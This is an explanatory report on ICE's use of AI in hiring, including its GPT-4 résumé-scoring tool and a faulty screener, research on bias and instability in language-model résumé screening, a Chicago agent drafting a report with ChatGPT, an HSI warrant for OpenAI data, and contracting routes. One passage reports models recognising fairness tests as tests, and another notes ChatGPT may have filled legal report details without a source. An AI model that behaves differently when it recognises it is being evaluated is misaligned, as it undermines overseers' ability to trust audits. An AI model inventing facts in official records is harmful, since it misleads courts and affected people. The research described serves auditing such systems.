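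Still, 60,000 is a surprisingly large number for one technology office, more than a quarter of all the applications ICE had announced by early January. Goetz also called the time saved "monumental" for an administration that wanted "as many boots on the ground as possible", a phrase that doesn't usually describe programmers. He may have been talking about work his staff did for the whole agency. Neither publication quotes him saying which jobs the 60,000 people had applied for, so the published accounts suggest technology jobs but don't confirm it.

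The two reports match closely enough to leave little doubt about what Goetz said. They are weaker evidence that the system worked, because he was describing his own office's success to an industry audience and, as far as either report shows, gave no error rate. He also didn't quite say that the AI had processed all 60,000 applications in those few days.

He told the audience that ICE had "human intervention at all checkpoints". How much protection this gave depends on what the humans did. Spending one minute on each of 60,000 résumés would have taken 1,000 hours, or about four full working days for 30 people. A strike team could have done that, but it could also have checked only a sample, or only the candidates the AI put forward. In the last case, reviewers could have caught people the AI had wrongly accepted but not those it had wrongly rejected.

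### Whether it was the same tool

FedScoop left open whether the GPT-4 tool was the one in NBC's story, and the accounts differ in several ways.

| | Tool that misclassified recruits (NBC News) | Goetz's résumé sorting (Nextgov, MeriTalk) | Inventory entry (FedScoop) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | In use by mid-fall 2025 | Before his talk in November 2025 | From January 2026 |
| Applicants | Future ICE officers | Probably technology staff | Job candidates at ICE |
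| Task | Find people with law enforcement experience | Sort applicants by qualifications | Give each candidate a score |
| Human review | By hand, once ICE found the error | A person validated the results | Unclear |
| Model named | None | None | GPT-4 |

The dates are the best evidence that the faulty tool and the GPT-4 tool were different. ICE was already correcting the faulty tool's errors in the fall, but the inventory lists the GPT-4 tool as starting in January. Even a pilot would have counted as a start, so a tool that was sorting recruits in October should have an earlier date. If they were the same tool, ICE either got the date wrong or treated a relaunched version as new. NBC News also wrote that ICE "initially" used the faulty tool to categorise résumés, which suggests that ICE had changed its method by the time the story appeared.

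The difference in tasks matters less, because a program that scores candidates could easily be made to sort them by experience, for example by giving points for police work and setting a cut-off. The inventory's short description would cover both that use and a more general ranking.

The type of error is another reason to doubt that GPT-4 was responsible. A simple text search would flag every résumé that contains "officer", but GPT-4 can normally tell a compliance officer from a police officer, and a job someone has held from one they want. GPT-4 could still be responsible if ICE instructed it to look for the word, or if the officials were simplifying a messier set of errors.

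The main argument for a single tool is that FedScoop mentioned only one résumé-screening entry for ICE in the inventory. A separate faulty tool should have had its own entry, even if ICE had already retired it. But DHS had omitted dozens of uses from its earlier reporting, and ICE may have decided that a keyword filter did not count as AI. Goetz's system raises the same difficulty, since it should also have been listed.

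ICE more likely used two tools than one. The GPT-4 tool may have replaced the faulty one, though only the timing suggests this. ICE found the error in the fall, reviewed résumés by hand and then started using a new screening tool in January. If the GPT-4 tool was the replacement, ICE adopted OpenAI's model to fix the problem that news coverage later linked to that model.

Whether Goetz and NBC's officials were describing the same system is less clear. Both accounts concern AI that ICE used on résumés in 2025, and the strike team's standardised data would have been useful for either purpose. Goetz also spoke within weeks of the error's discovery, so the human checks he praised could have been the new manual reviews. But if his 60,000 applicants wanted technology jobs, the LEO program did not apply to them.

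Some coverage claimed more than officials had said. Futurism called the faulty tool "an untested large language model", though NBC's report did not describe it as untested or as a language model. *Incident 1343* (2026), an entry in the AI Incident Database's public collection of reported AI failures, listed the tool and its developers as unknown.

### What investigators asked

On 13 February 2026, members of the New Democrat Coalition (2026), a group of House Democrats, wrote to DHS, ICE and CBP with 21 questions about training. They cited the AI error and the figure of 200, but none of their questions concerned the tool.

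In December 2025, before NBC's story, House Homeland Security Democrats (2025) asked GAO to review ICE's hiring surge. They wanted to know how many recruits had begun field work before completing their training and background checks. The review could reveal misclassified recruits, regardless of which software had sorted them.

The most direct question came in a 30 July 2026 letter from House Oversight Democrats and Senator Blumenthal. They asked FLETC how many people had been removed from the online course because of "an artificial intelligence screening error", and requested an answer by 13 August. The count could confirm or contradict DHS's figure of 200, but it would not identify the model, because they did not ask who had made the tool. FLETC was also an odd choice for questions about software that ICE used to sort applicants, since it trains recruits after ICE has selected them.

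A public records request produced a whistleblower complaint about ICE hiring, but the complaint dates from August 2025, before ICE found the résumé error. The whistleblower, who oversaw the vetting of recruits, described missing fingerprint and credit checks. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in September 2026 that his concerns had become part of an inspector general's audit of vetting, which was still under way. The audit could reveal more about another way ICE uses AI, because Goetz had said the agency was also using it to screen background checks.

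## Controlled tests of language models that score résumés

ICE has published no figures on how accurately its résumé tool scored applicants, and in January 2026 it listed the tool's pre-deployment testing as unfinished. The closest substitute is a group of experiments in which researchers gave other language models résumés that the researchers had written or altered. These experiments do not measure ICE's tool, whose instructions, cut-off and exact GPT-4 version are not public, but they show what kinds of mistakes such tools make and how much those mistakes vary between models.

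### From résumé to score

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) describes how an organisation might build a résumé screener around a language model. The software first extracts the text of each application. It then sends the model the résumé, the job's requirements and an instruction, and the model returns a number, a category, or a yes or no. The software applies the organisation's rule to that result, for example that everyone who scores 70 or more advances. A recruiter then reviews the results and decides whom to contact.

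Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, used a few sentences to tell the model to act as a hiring manager, read one job posting and one candidate's profile, and answer "yes" or "no". Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, had models score résumés one at a time against a list of the occupation's skills and tasks. Any ranking came from sorting these scores.

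A cut-off can turn a trivial difference in scores into a rejection. If the cut-off is 70 and a model gives a résumé 71, but would have given it 69 in a different layout, the layout decides whether the applicant is rejected. The same two points would not matter to an applicant who scored 90 or 40. ICE had about 22 applications for each planned post, so a tool that sorted them would have needed a high cut-off, and many good applicants could have scored close to it.

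Asking for a score was probably a sensible choice. Roy and colleagues tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 job roles and asked for six kinds of answer. Numerical scores generally reflected changes in qualifications better than pass-or-fail answers did. When the models had to choose between two résumés, their order affected the choice.

### Picking the better applicant

Researchers rarely know for certain which of two real applicants is better qualified, so for *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) built pairs of résumés whose relative qualifications were known. They generated résumés that met the requirements of real job descriptions, then made stronger or weaker copies by adding or removing one, two or three relevant qualifications. They asked nine models to pick the better résumé in each pair or decline to choose.

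GPT-4o mini, a small, later relative of GPT-4, is the closest of the nine models to the one ICE named. The table shows how often GPT-4o mini and the newer GPT-5 picked the better résumé. In each range, the lower figure is for résumés written by Anthropic's Claude and the higher is for those written by Google's Gemini.

| Difference between the two résumés | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| One qualification | 50–59% | 83–90% |
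| Two qualifications | 74–90% | 93–98% |
| Three qualifications | 86–97% | 98–99% |

Only 7 per cent of GPT-4o mini's errors were choices of the weaker résumé, and the rest were refusals to choose. If that split held for the hardest pairs, where it scored 50 per cent, the model picked the weaker résumé about three times in 100, compared with about 50 for random guessing. In a tool that scores applicants one at a time, the nearest equivalent of a refusal is a tie. A tie does no harm if both applicants clear the cut-off, but if both fall below it, the agency loses the better one.

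The models probably perform worse in practice than these figures suggest, because real résumés are messier. On anonymised résumés that people had posted to Reddit, GPT-4o mini's average fell from 80 to 70 per cent and GPT-5's from 94 to 87 per cent.

Vague criteria made the task slightly harder. The models averaged 85 per cent when the résumés differed in educational credentials and 81 per cent when they differed in soft skills, such as passion or curiosity. Criteria that sound precise can also be vague. "Law enforcement experience" doesn't specify whether prison guards or military police count, and if ICE's instruction didn't either, GPT-4 would have had to classify them without guidance. The tool that reportedly flagged every résumé containing "officer" used a criterion that was precise but wrong.

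### The same facts in different words

Two people with the same career can describe it very differently, and a good screener should give them about the same score. To test this, Chen and Xiao created 102 fictional candidates across 17 occupations and wrote five versions of each candidate's résumé: the original, a wordier version, one in paragraphs, one with AI-polished prose, and one with layout damage like that caused by software extracting text from a document. They used an automatic check to discard versions that changed the facts.

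They then compared candidates in pairs and counted how often a new presentation changed which one scored higher. In six small, openly available models, the higher scorer changed in 28.5 to 45.6 per cent of comparisons. The most accurate, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, ranked the stronger candidate higher 78 per cent of the time but still changed 29.6 per cent of its decisions.

Those rates overstate the problem because they include changes from a tie to a narrow lead, and about a fifth of the pairs were of equally qualified candidates, whose order hardly matters. Some changes corrected an earlier mistake. GPT-4 is much larger than any of these models and may be more stable, since Castleman and colleagues found that larger, newer models were generally more accurate. But even a fraction of the instability would matter near a strict cut-off.

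A model may also favour prose like its own. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reports evidence of this from an experiment based on 2,245 résumés that people wrote before generative AI was common. If GPT-4 has the same tendency, an applicant to ICE who had polished a résumé with ChatGPT could have gained a small advantage over one who hadn't.

Rewording the prompt seems to matter less than rewriting the résumé. Castleman and colleagues got similar results from three versions of their prompts. But Chen and Xiao found that a more technical change had a large effect. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 62 to 78 per cent when they put the request in the chat format the model was trained to use. An agency that buys a capable model could therefore lose much of its accuracy by setting it up carelessly.

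### Names and the direction of bias

The best-known audits of AI hiring tools found bias against Black applicants. In 2024, University of Washington researchers reported that three models ranking résumés favoured white-associated names 85 per cent of the time. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) used three models from that line of research and ranked résumés by how closely their text matched the job description. Asking GPT-4 for a score is a different method, so the 85 per cent figure is a poor guide to ICE's tool.

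In a larger and more relevant test, Gao and colleagues gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications for real entry-level jobs. The applications in each pair were identical except for the candidate's name. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, advanced candidates with white-associated names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black-associated names. A field experiment with human recruiters at large US companies had found a gap of 1.6 points.

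None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names by 0.37 to 3.01 points, although two of those results were no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of models tested. GPT-4o mini favoured Black names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4 mini showed no clear preference. The original GPT-4, also from 2023, was not among the 14 models tested, so the results don't show whether it shared GPT-3.5's bias.

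Newer models may have almost no demographic bias. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra. They fixed their main test in advance and changed only the names on each application. None of their 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups remained statistically significant after correction. Black names received ratings 0.047 of a point higher on a five-point scale, and yes-or-no decisions differed by 0.2 percentage points. When the models ranked four applicants, being listed first had an effect about twice as large as any demographic difference, but the estimates were too uncertain to show that it was larger.

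The studies disagree on direction partly because they test different models. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés bearing names with nameless copies. One version of Gemini scored an underqualified résumé lower when it had a Black, Hispanic or white name, while one version of Claude scored two stronger résumés higher with any of those names. Gao and colleagues suggest that AI companies' efforts to train out bias first pushed the models past neutral and later brought them closer to it. Castleman and colleagues found that models choosing between equally qualified candidates chose white men least often, although GPT-5 was again close to even. The low rate for white men led them to suspect a similar overcorrection. Neither group tested this plausible explanation by comparing a model before and after such training.

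*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) found, across 14.8 million prompts, that different signals of the same group changed both the size and the direction of the measured bias. Removing names doesn't fully prevent bias either. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 4,100 anonymised résumés that still contained subtle cultural markers. In a follow-up with four smaller models and two reworded prompts, Chinese- or Caucasian-associated résumés always scored best, and Malay- or Tamil-associated ones scored worst in seven of eight runs. The gap persisted even when the models were told that identical candidates should get identical scores.

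Some tests are also easy to recognise. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models their own earlier requests and asked what the purpose had been, the models identified the obvious name comparisons as fairness tests 89 per cent of the time. They had ranked all the candidates in those comparisons equal. They may have done so because they recognised the test, but they also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties may simply reflect identical qualifications.

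On this evidence, a recent OpenAI model would probably show little bias in either direction based on applicants' names. This is much less certain for a 2023 version of GPT-4, or for cues such as clubs, languages and neighbourhoods.

### The four-fifths rule

US employers have long checked for unequal outcomes with the four-fifths rule, which divides the share of one group that advances by the share that advances in the most successful group. If 60 of 100 applicants in one group advance and 40 of 100 in another, the ratio is 40 ÷ 60, or 0.67. A ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign that the selection method may be discriminatory, but it isn't proof, and it means little in small groups. If 6 of 10 people advance in one group and 4 of 10 in the other, the ratio is still 0.67, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

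The ratio also depends heavily on how strict the cut-off is. Gao and colleagues found a 2.12-point gap for GPT-3.5. If 60 per cent of white applicants advance, that gap means 57.88 per cent of Black applicants do, a ratio of 0.96. If only 5 per cent of white applicants advance, roughly the share of applicants ICE said it hired, the same gap gives a ratio of 0.58. In practice the gap would probably change with the cut-off, so an agency would have to test its tool at the cut-off it used.

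A tool can pass every name-swapping test and still fail the four-fifths rule. Most US police officers are men, so a tool that gave points for police experience would tend to advance a larger share of men even if it ignored names. The legal question would then be whether police experience was relevant to the job. ICE would have a reasonable case that it was relevant for deportation officers, but a much weaker case for programmers.

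The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Trump administration has been dismantling. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the guidelines were unlawful and unconstitutional because they encouraged employers to take race into account. In July the Office of Personnel Management removed them from federal hiring regulations but kept the requirements that hiring practices be job-related and free of prohibited discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against job discrimination, planned to rescind its part of the guidelines in November, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the White House was reviewing the proposal by October. The guidelines were still in the federal regulations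 when ICE reportedly began using its tool, so the four-fifths rule was an official standard for most or all of the short time the tool was in use.

### Reviewers who follow the recommendation

Employers often point to human review as the safeguard. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) mentions a survey in which 80 per cent of organisations with AI hiring tools said they didn't reject applicants without human review. Wilson and colleagues tested how well human reviewers resist biased advice.

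The researchers recruited 575 people online, 528 of whom provided usable data, and analysed 1,526 hiring decisions for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. For each decision, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Two of the candidates were white men and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men, all four equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified. Anyone who rejected the unqualified candidate therefore had to choose two men from one racial group and one from the other. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations, which let them control how biased the advice was.

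For high-status jobs, participants who saw no recommendations favoured the white candidates 49 per cent of the time. This rose to 75 per cent when the simulated AI moderately favoured white candidates, almost exactly the AI's own rate, and to 90 per cent when it recommended only white candidates. When the AI favoured the other candidates to the same degrees, the rate fell to 25 and 9 per cent respectively. Even participants who considered the recommendations poor or unimportant moved towards them in some conditions.

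These are very large effects, but the setting made it easy to defer to the model. Participants were not professional recruiters and had little time. The four candidates were also equally good, so following the advice was a reasonable way to break a tie. Recruiters may resist more when the recommended candidate is visibly worse. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya, 2026) found that recruiters on a real hiring platform who searched for candidates themselves produced lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's, and that more deliberation made the results fairer still.

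Some tools also write a summary of each résumé, and a busy recruiter may read only that. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly a million summaries that four models wrote after the names on the résumés were changed. The facts stayed largely the same, but the evaluative language varied slightly with the name, mostly in extreme cases. A recruiter who checked the summary against the résumé for factual errors would probably miss this.

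ICE's known hiring error differed in that it let through people who lacked the required experience. Wilson and colleagues' simulated AI never recommended the unqualified candidate, so their results don't show how often reviewers would have caught that mistake. But even without such a recommendation, participants chose that candidate in 345 of the original 2,300 trials, or 15 per cent. The researchers treated those choices as lapses of attention and excluded them from the analysis. An agency that relied on hurried reviewers to catch a model's errors couldn't exclude such lapses from its hiring decisions.

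## Court records on immigration agents and ChatGPT

Almost everything known about the GPT-4 résumé tool comes from DHS's inventory entry. Two court records that became public in the autumn of 2025 concern ChatGPT itself. In Chicago, a federal judge described video of an immigration agent using ChatGPT to write a report. In Maine, a court unsealed a warrant in which ICE investigators demanded a ChatGPT user's data from OpenAI.

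### The footage from Chicago

On 6 October 2025 a group of journalists, protesters and clergy sued DHS and other federal agencies over agents' use of force during Operation Midway Blitz, the immigration crackdown in the Chicago area. US District Judge Sara Ellis restricted the agents' use of tear gas and similar weapons in early November. She gave her reasons two weeks later in *Chicago Headline Club v. Noem* (2025), a 233-page opinion of the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois. In a footnote she wrote that at least one agent had asked ChatGPT to compile a narrative for a report from a brief sentence about an encounter and several images. She cited 42 seconds of body-camera video from 3 October.

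The plaintiffs' lawyers released 43 of the videos in late November, and the Chicago Tribune's *Bodycam footage from Operation Midway Blitz released* (2025) describes this one in detail. At 8:48 a.m., the agent is typing on a phone in the passenger seat of a moving vehicle. One of his messages reads "Long format like yesterday's." ChatGPT returns a first-person account that gives the time as 8:40. In it, the agent has more than six years' experience and is working in uniform from an unmarked vehicle. He sees a man "loitering while seated in a vehicle", approaches and begins "a consensual encounter". The text continues below the screen, but the agent doesn't scroll down to read it.

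The message about "yesterday's" suggests that the agent had done this at least once before. ChatGPT also had more material than Ellis's short description implies. Its reply mentions a "go-by", meaning a sample report to copy, and identifiers taken from documents the agent had provided, which may be what the images showed. The stock phrases about experience and uniform could have come from the go-by. But ChatGPT must have taken the account of what the man in the car did that morning from the agent's sentence or the images, or generated it without a source. The visible part of the exchange doesn't show which.

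The difference matters because some of those phrases have legal consequences. Officers don't need grounds for suspicion to talk to someone who is free to leave, so calling an encounter consensual amounts to calling the approach lawful. A language model may well write "consensual" because such reports usually contain the word, even if the man could not have driven away.

Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, called the episode "a nightmare scenario" in an Associated Press story by Lauer (2025), *ICE agents using AI ‘may explain the inaccuracy of these reports’*. He was concerned about reports on the use of force. Courts judge force largely from the perspective of the officer who used it, so the report has to record what that officer saw and thought, and ChatGPT had no access to either beyond what the agent typed. The images are also a problem, because companies that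 sell report-writing software to police mostly restrict it to body-camera audio and say that programs working from pictures aren't yet good enough.

### What Ellis concluded

Several news reports, including Lauer's and *Federal agents engaged in widespread misrepresentations to justify use of force* (Rivera, Markoff and colleagues, 2025), said that the agent was writing a use-of-force report. Ellis more carefully called the document "a report", and added that "to the extent that" agents used ChatGPT for their use-of-force reports, this further undermined their credibility and "may explain the inaccuracy of these reports". The text visible in the video describes a man being approached in his car and mentions no force before it runs off the screen, so it may have been an ordinary arrest report.

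Ellis distrusted the agents' reports for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT, because she had compared them with the video and found that they repeatedly disagreed. One agent wrote that protesters outside the ICE building in Broadview on 26 September were "becoming increasingly hostile", but the footage showed them just standing at least 30 feet away when agents first fired pepper balls and tear gas. Agents also reported that a cyclist in the Albany Park neighbourhood had thrown a bicycle at them, but the video showed agents taking a protester's bicycle and throwing it aside. Ellis found the government's evidence as a whole "simply not credible".

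She did not trace any of these errors to a chatbot, and there is good reason to doubt that ChatGPT explains many of them. Gregory Bovino, the Border Patrol chief who led the operation, first claimed that a rock had hit him before he threw tear gas, then testified that one had nearly hit him, and then admitted that nobody had thrown one until afterwards. He gave that testimony in person, which shows that officials could give inaccurate accounts without software. Software that fills gaps with plausible sentences could still have made the problem worse.

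### What happened on appeal

The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, had suspended the injunction on 19 November, the day before Ellis published her opinion. In December the plaintiffs asked to drop the case because the operation appeared to have ended, and Ellis dismissed it on 22 January 2026. The government then asked the appeals court to wipe out the injunction, and two of the three judges agreed in the Seventh Circuit's *Chicago Headline Club v. Noem* (2026), decided on 5 March.

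The majority wrote that the case seemed moot and that the injunction had been far too broad. They were also uneasy that Ellis had disbelieved the government's witnesses across the board, and that no higher court would ever review that decision because the plaintiffs had abandoned the case. They therefore warned that future cases should not adopt her findings "without further, more detailed analysis". Judge Frank Easterbrook dissented on procedural grounds, arguing that the court should have dismissed the appeal and left her order alone because neither side wanted to continue.

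None of the three judges mentioned ChatGPT. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Chicago Headline Club v. Noem* describes the decision as vacating both the injunction and the fact-finding, but the court's formal order vacates only the injunction. Either way, Ellis's general assessment of the agents' honesty now carries little authority. Her statement that one agent used ChatGPT has lost much less authority, because it rests on a public video that the Tribune's reporters described independently. When QuitGPT's website went live in early February, the appeals court had suspended the injunction but not yet vacated it.

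### ICE or the Border Patrol

Fortune's headline on Lauer's story referred to "ICE agents". Ellis's footnote doesn't identify the agent's employer, but the agent was probably from the Border Patrol, which is part of CBP. FOX 32 Chicago's *Judge's 200-page report reveals new details on federal immigration crackdown in Chicago* described him as a CBP agent without giving a source.

Other passages in the opinion support that description. Bovino testified that about 99 per cent of CBP's agents had body cameras, whereas ICE's special response officers in Chicago had none. Some of ICE's ordinary officers may have worn them, however. The ChatGPT text is stronger evidence because it places the agent in an unmarked government vehicle and in full uniform "with visible identifiers". This closely matches a CBP document that Ellis quoted, which describes strike teams of uniformed Border Patrol agents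 "with clear identifiers", two or three to an unmarked vehicle. Ellis also attached the footnote to a passage about the reliability of CBP's reports.

If this is right, the video is evidence about immigration enforcement but not about ICE. That distinction matters for any claim that ICE uses OpenAI's products, though someone boycotting OpenAI over the crackdown might not care much about it, since the two agencies worked side by side in Chicago.

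### What DHS allowed

DHS had rules on commercial chatbots, and the agent appears to have broken them. From 2023, employees could use tools such as ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, but only with publicly available information (Boyce (2024), *DHS's Responsible Use of Generative AI Tools*). FedScoop reported that the department withdrew this permission in May 2025 because it now had its own chatbot. The following month, the Coast Guard, which is part of DHS, told its members that the new policy barred them from using commercial tools like ChatGPT for work (Murray (2025), *Coast Guard updates policy on using Generative AI tools*).

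The video dates from just over three months later. DHS was drafting another generative AI policy in the meantime, so it may have relaxed the ban or made exceptions by then. But the agent's use would also have broken the older, looser rule, because details of a stop and a person's identifying documents are not public information.

CBP had its own directive on AI, apparently issued in September (U.S. Customs and Border Protection, 2025). *Here are Custom and Border Protection's rules for using AI* quotes its instruction that staff review and verify any AI-generated material before sharing it or acting on it. The agent may have read the whole narrative after the clip ended.

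DHS did not respond to Lauer's questions, and Rivera and colleagues at the Chicago station ABC7 had received no reply either. Lauer wrote that it was unclear whether the department had any policy on agents' use of AI. DHS did have a policy on commercial chatbots, but because it did not respond, it is unclear whether anyone enforced that policy or disciplined the agent.

Katie Kinsey of the Policing Project at New York University also raised a privacy concern. She told Lauer that if the agent was using the public version of ChatGPT, he lost control of the images as soon as he uploaded them, and they could enter the public domain. That overstates the danger, since uploading images gives OpenAI a copy but does not publish them. Still, a private company would hold pictures from a federal law enforcement operation on terms that DHS had not negotiated.

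### One agent and an agency programme

The inventory entry is ICE's own report of an official tool, but nobody outside the government has described seeing that tool work. A judge and several journalists watched the Chicago video, which shows ChatGPT producing text for one man using a phone. The video doesn't show that CBP bought ChatGPT, approved it or knew that he was using it.

The inventory would not have revealed the agent's use of ChatGPT either. It doesn't cover an employee's unauthorised use of an app. Even if DHS had permitted it, the department could have reported it collectively, as agencies may do for drafting and other office uses.

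It is unknown how many other agents did the same. Ellis mentioned only one example after reviewing many hours of footage, but this is weak evidence that the practice was rare. CBP's directive requires agents to record enforcement encounters, and people usually write their reports afterward, so a camera would catch an agent using ChatGPT only if it happened to be running, as this one was.

OpenAI's role is also different. The agent apparently used ChatGPT as any member of the public could, so OpenAI was not supplying the government directly or indirectly. However, ChatGPT is the product that the boycott asked people to cancel.

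### The warrant for a user's data

Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) is ICE's criminal investigation branch, separate from its deportation branch. In October 2025, Forbes reported that HSI had obtained a federal search warrant asking OpenAI for user data, which Forbes called the first known warrant of its kind (Brewster, 2025, *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant*). The warrant had been unsealed in Maine the week before.

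HSI was trying to identify the administrator of several child abuse sites on the dark web. The suspect told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and shared specific prompts and all or part of the answers, according to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2025). Investigators then had prompts that OpenAI could search for in its records. The government has since arrested a suspect. heise's *Precedent* describes the case as a sign that US law enforcement now treats AI chatbots as a source of evidence, as it has long treated other online services.

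A search warrant is a judge's order to hand over particular records, based on probable cause to believe they contain evidence of a crime. A company that complies with such a warrant does not supply ICE with a tool, and HSI did not gain the use of any OpenAI model through this one. OpenAI could not lawfully have ignored it. The same agents could have served a similar warrant on an email provider or a phone company.

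OpenAI has some choice in how much data it keeps and how hard it contests demands it considers too broad, and it has more choice when no judge is involved. OpenAI (2025) requires a subpoena, court order, search warrant or equivalent before it gives US authorities a user's data, except in emergencies. DHS can issue some subpoenas on its own authority, but a company that refuses one can force the department to go to court to enforce it. ChatGPT users who worry about ICE therefore have a reason to care how OpenAI handles their data, but this concern is separate from the complaint about OpenAI supplying the agency with software.

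OpenAI publishes figures on government requests every six months. Those for July to December 2025 were:

| Type of request | Received | Led to disclosure | Accounts affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account details, such as name, email address and payment information | 224 | 146 (65%) | 307 |
| Content, such as prompts, files and ChatGPT's answers | 75 | 62 (83%) | 84 |
| Emergencies involving a risk of death or serious injury | 10 | 1 (10%) | 1 |

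Requests for content led to disclosure more often than requests for account details, probably because content requests generally have a judge's approval. OpenAI disclosed data from at most 392 accounts through these channels, or about one for every two million of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million users at the time. That total excludes national security demands, which the law lets companies report only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 of them.

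OpenAI received 75 requests for content in six months, so such demands were no longer unusual. The figures don't separate requests by agency or country, so they don't show how many came from ICE or whether the Maine warrant is among them. Stanford CIS had also pointed out that "first known" did not rule out earlier warrants still under seal.

Both court records had been public for more than two months when QuitGPT's website went live, but the campaign based its claim about ICE on the résumé-screening tool. The inventory entry was better evidence for that claim because in it ICE reported using an OpenAI model for its own work. The Chicago video would have tied ChatGPT more vividly to the crackdown, but using it would have meant relying on a man who probably worked for the Border Patrol and was apparently breaking his department's rules.

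## Contracts and other routes into government

Spending records, resellers' awards and press reports up to early December 2026 show no contract between OpenAI and ICE. The résumé tool most likely reached ICE through a contractor, which ICE identified only as "AIS". OpenAI has other federal customers, including the Pentagon. In 2024, DHS named it as a partner in a set of trials, one of them at a branch of ICE.

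### The vendor of the résumé tool

FedScoop's report on the inventory named the tool's model but not its vendor. AI Analytics' *The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it* reprints the entries in which agencies named a supplier for a high-impact use. For the résumé tool, ICE wrote "AIS" and described the work as "Contracting and In House", so a contractor and the agency's own staff probably both worked on it. ICE also reported the tool as deployed, which makes it less likely that January was only the start of a pilot.

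"AIS" probably stands for Applied Information Sciences, a company in Reston, Virginia. Its profile on HigherGov, a contract-tracking site, includes the phrase "Experts in Microsoft Cloud". The match is unconfirmed, and other firms could use the same initials. AI Analytics also warns that a name in the vendor field doesn't prove the company holds a federal contract.

If the match is right, GPT-4 most likely ran in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. ICE was already paying for Azure. Starbridge, a company that tracks public purchasing, lists two awards for ICE's Azure environment that took effect on 5 September 2025, four months before the tool's start date. Their descriptions are identical, so they could be two records of one purchase. FedScoop reported that ICE had also developed a translation tool with Azure and used it in immigration interviews from June 2025. This evidence is consistent with ICE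 running GPT-4 in Azure but doesn't prove it.

Some agencies did name OpenAI as a vendor. The Drug Enforcement Administration named it for a trial chatbot that answers employees' policy questions. The Social Security Administration wrote "Microsoft / OpenAI" for two tools, one of which helps with vocational assessments in disability cases. An agency could therefore name both the cloud company and the model's developer.

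No DHS entry in AI Analytics' list names OpenAI. But the list covers only 115 of the government's 445 high-impact uses, because agencies left the vendor field blank for the rest. ICE also wrote "Law Enforcement Sensitive" instead of naming a vendor for four facial recognition uses, though OpenAI is unlikely to supply those.

### What spending records can miss

The lack of a known contract is weaker evidence than it sounds, because OpenAI has had federal contracts that almost nobody noticed. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed amid degradation of transparency* describes a $3.5 million deal to provide "AI platform training" to the military's cyberwarfare command. It was OpenAI's largest public payout from the federal government, yet the only earlier discussion by a human author that Poulson found was a LinkedIn post.

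Awards called "other transaction agreements" are part of the explanation. They fall outside the ordinary procurement rules, so agencies don't have to disclose them on USAspending, the main public website for federal spending. The Pentagon favours them for AI. The government has also been phasing out anonymous access to a second procurement database. In late February 2026, that database's website began redirecting visitors to one that requires a login for some records.

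The databases can also list contracts that don't exist. Poulson found two fake $1 subcontracts to OpenAI that a security researcher had planted to expose a flaw. Someone who searched for OpenAI's name and didn't check further could have reported them as real.

Even complete records of ICE's contracts would not reveal every supplier, because they show which company ICE pays but usually not what that company spends on cloud computing and language models. A ChatGPT licence for the whole agency would be hard to keep quiet, but a small purchase or a short trial could easily go unnoticed.

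At a conference in May 2026, ICE assistant director Matthew Elliston said of the agency's AI work that "Palantir is our big partner", according to FedScoop's *ICE work with AI agents is minimal, CIO says* (2026). His remark is some evidence against a large deal with OpenAI, but it doesn't show whose language models Palantir's tools use.

### How a model reaches an agency indirectly

A tool like ICE's can use an OpenAI model without OpenAI ever dealing with the agency. If the résumé tool ran in Azure, it would have worked roughly like this:

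1. OpenAI trains the model and lets Microsoft run copies of it in Microsoft's own data centres, some of which serve only government customers.
2. The agency rents computing in that cloud, often through a reseller.
3. A contractor writes the software that recruiters use, which sends each résumé to the model and gets a score back.

OpenAI would probably not see the résumés. UC San Diego, which offers its staff OpenAI models through Azure, tells them that Microsoft does not share their data with OpenAI or use it to train models. ICE's arrangement may have differed, but if it was similar, OpenAI could not have learned what ICE was doing from the traffic.

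GovWorx, whose software reviews emergency calls, radio traffic and body-camera recordings, documents an arrangement of this kind. It evaluates the material with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and directs readers to Microsoft's documentation on OpenAI models in Azure Government. It transcribes recordings with another OpenAI model, Whisper, on its own servers. Whisper is open source, so OpenAI earns nothing when a contractor uses it this way and can't cut off access. A police department using GovWorx's software might see OpenAI mentioned only in the technical documentation.

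When an agency pays for a model through Azure, OpenAI's income depends on its agreement with Microsoft, and ICE's records would not show OpenAI's share. For résumé scoring, the total would be small. Cloud companies charge for language models by the token, a unit a little shorter than an average English word. If each résumé and its instructions came to 2,000 tokens, at $10 per million tokens, scoring all 220,000 applications that ICE had announced by early January would cost $4,400, or $13,200 at three times that price, before Microsoft took its share. ICE probably scored far fewer, given the tool's late start. The contractor's fee for building the software could have been much larger, but OpenAI would have no claim on it.

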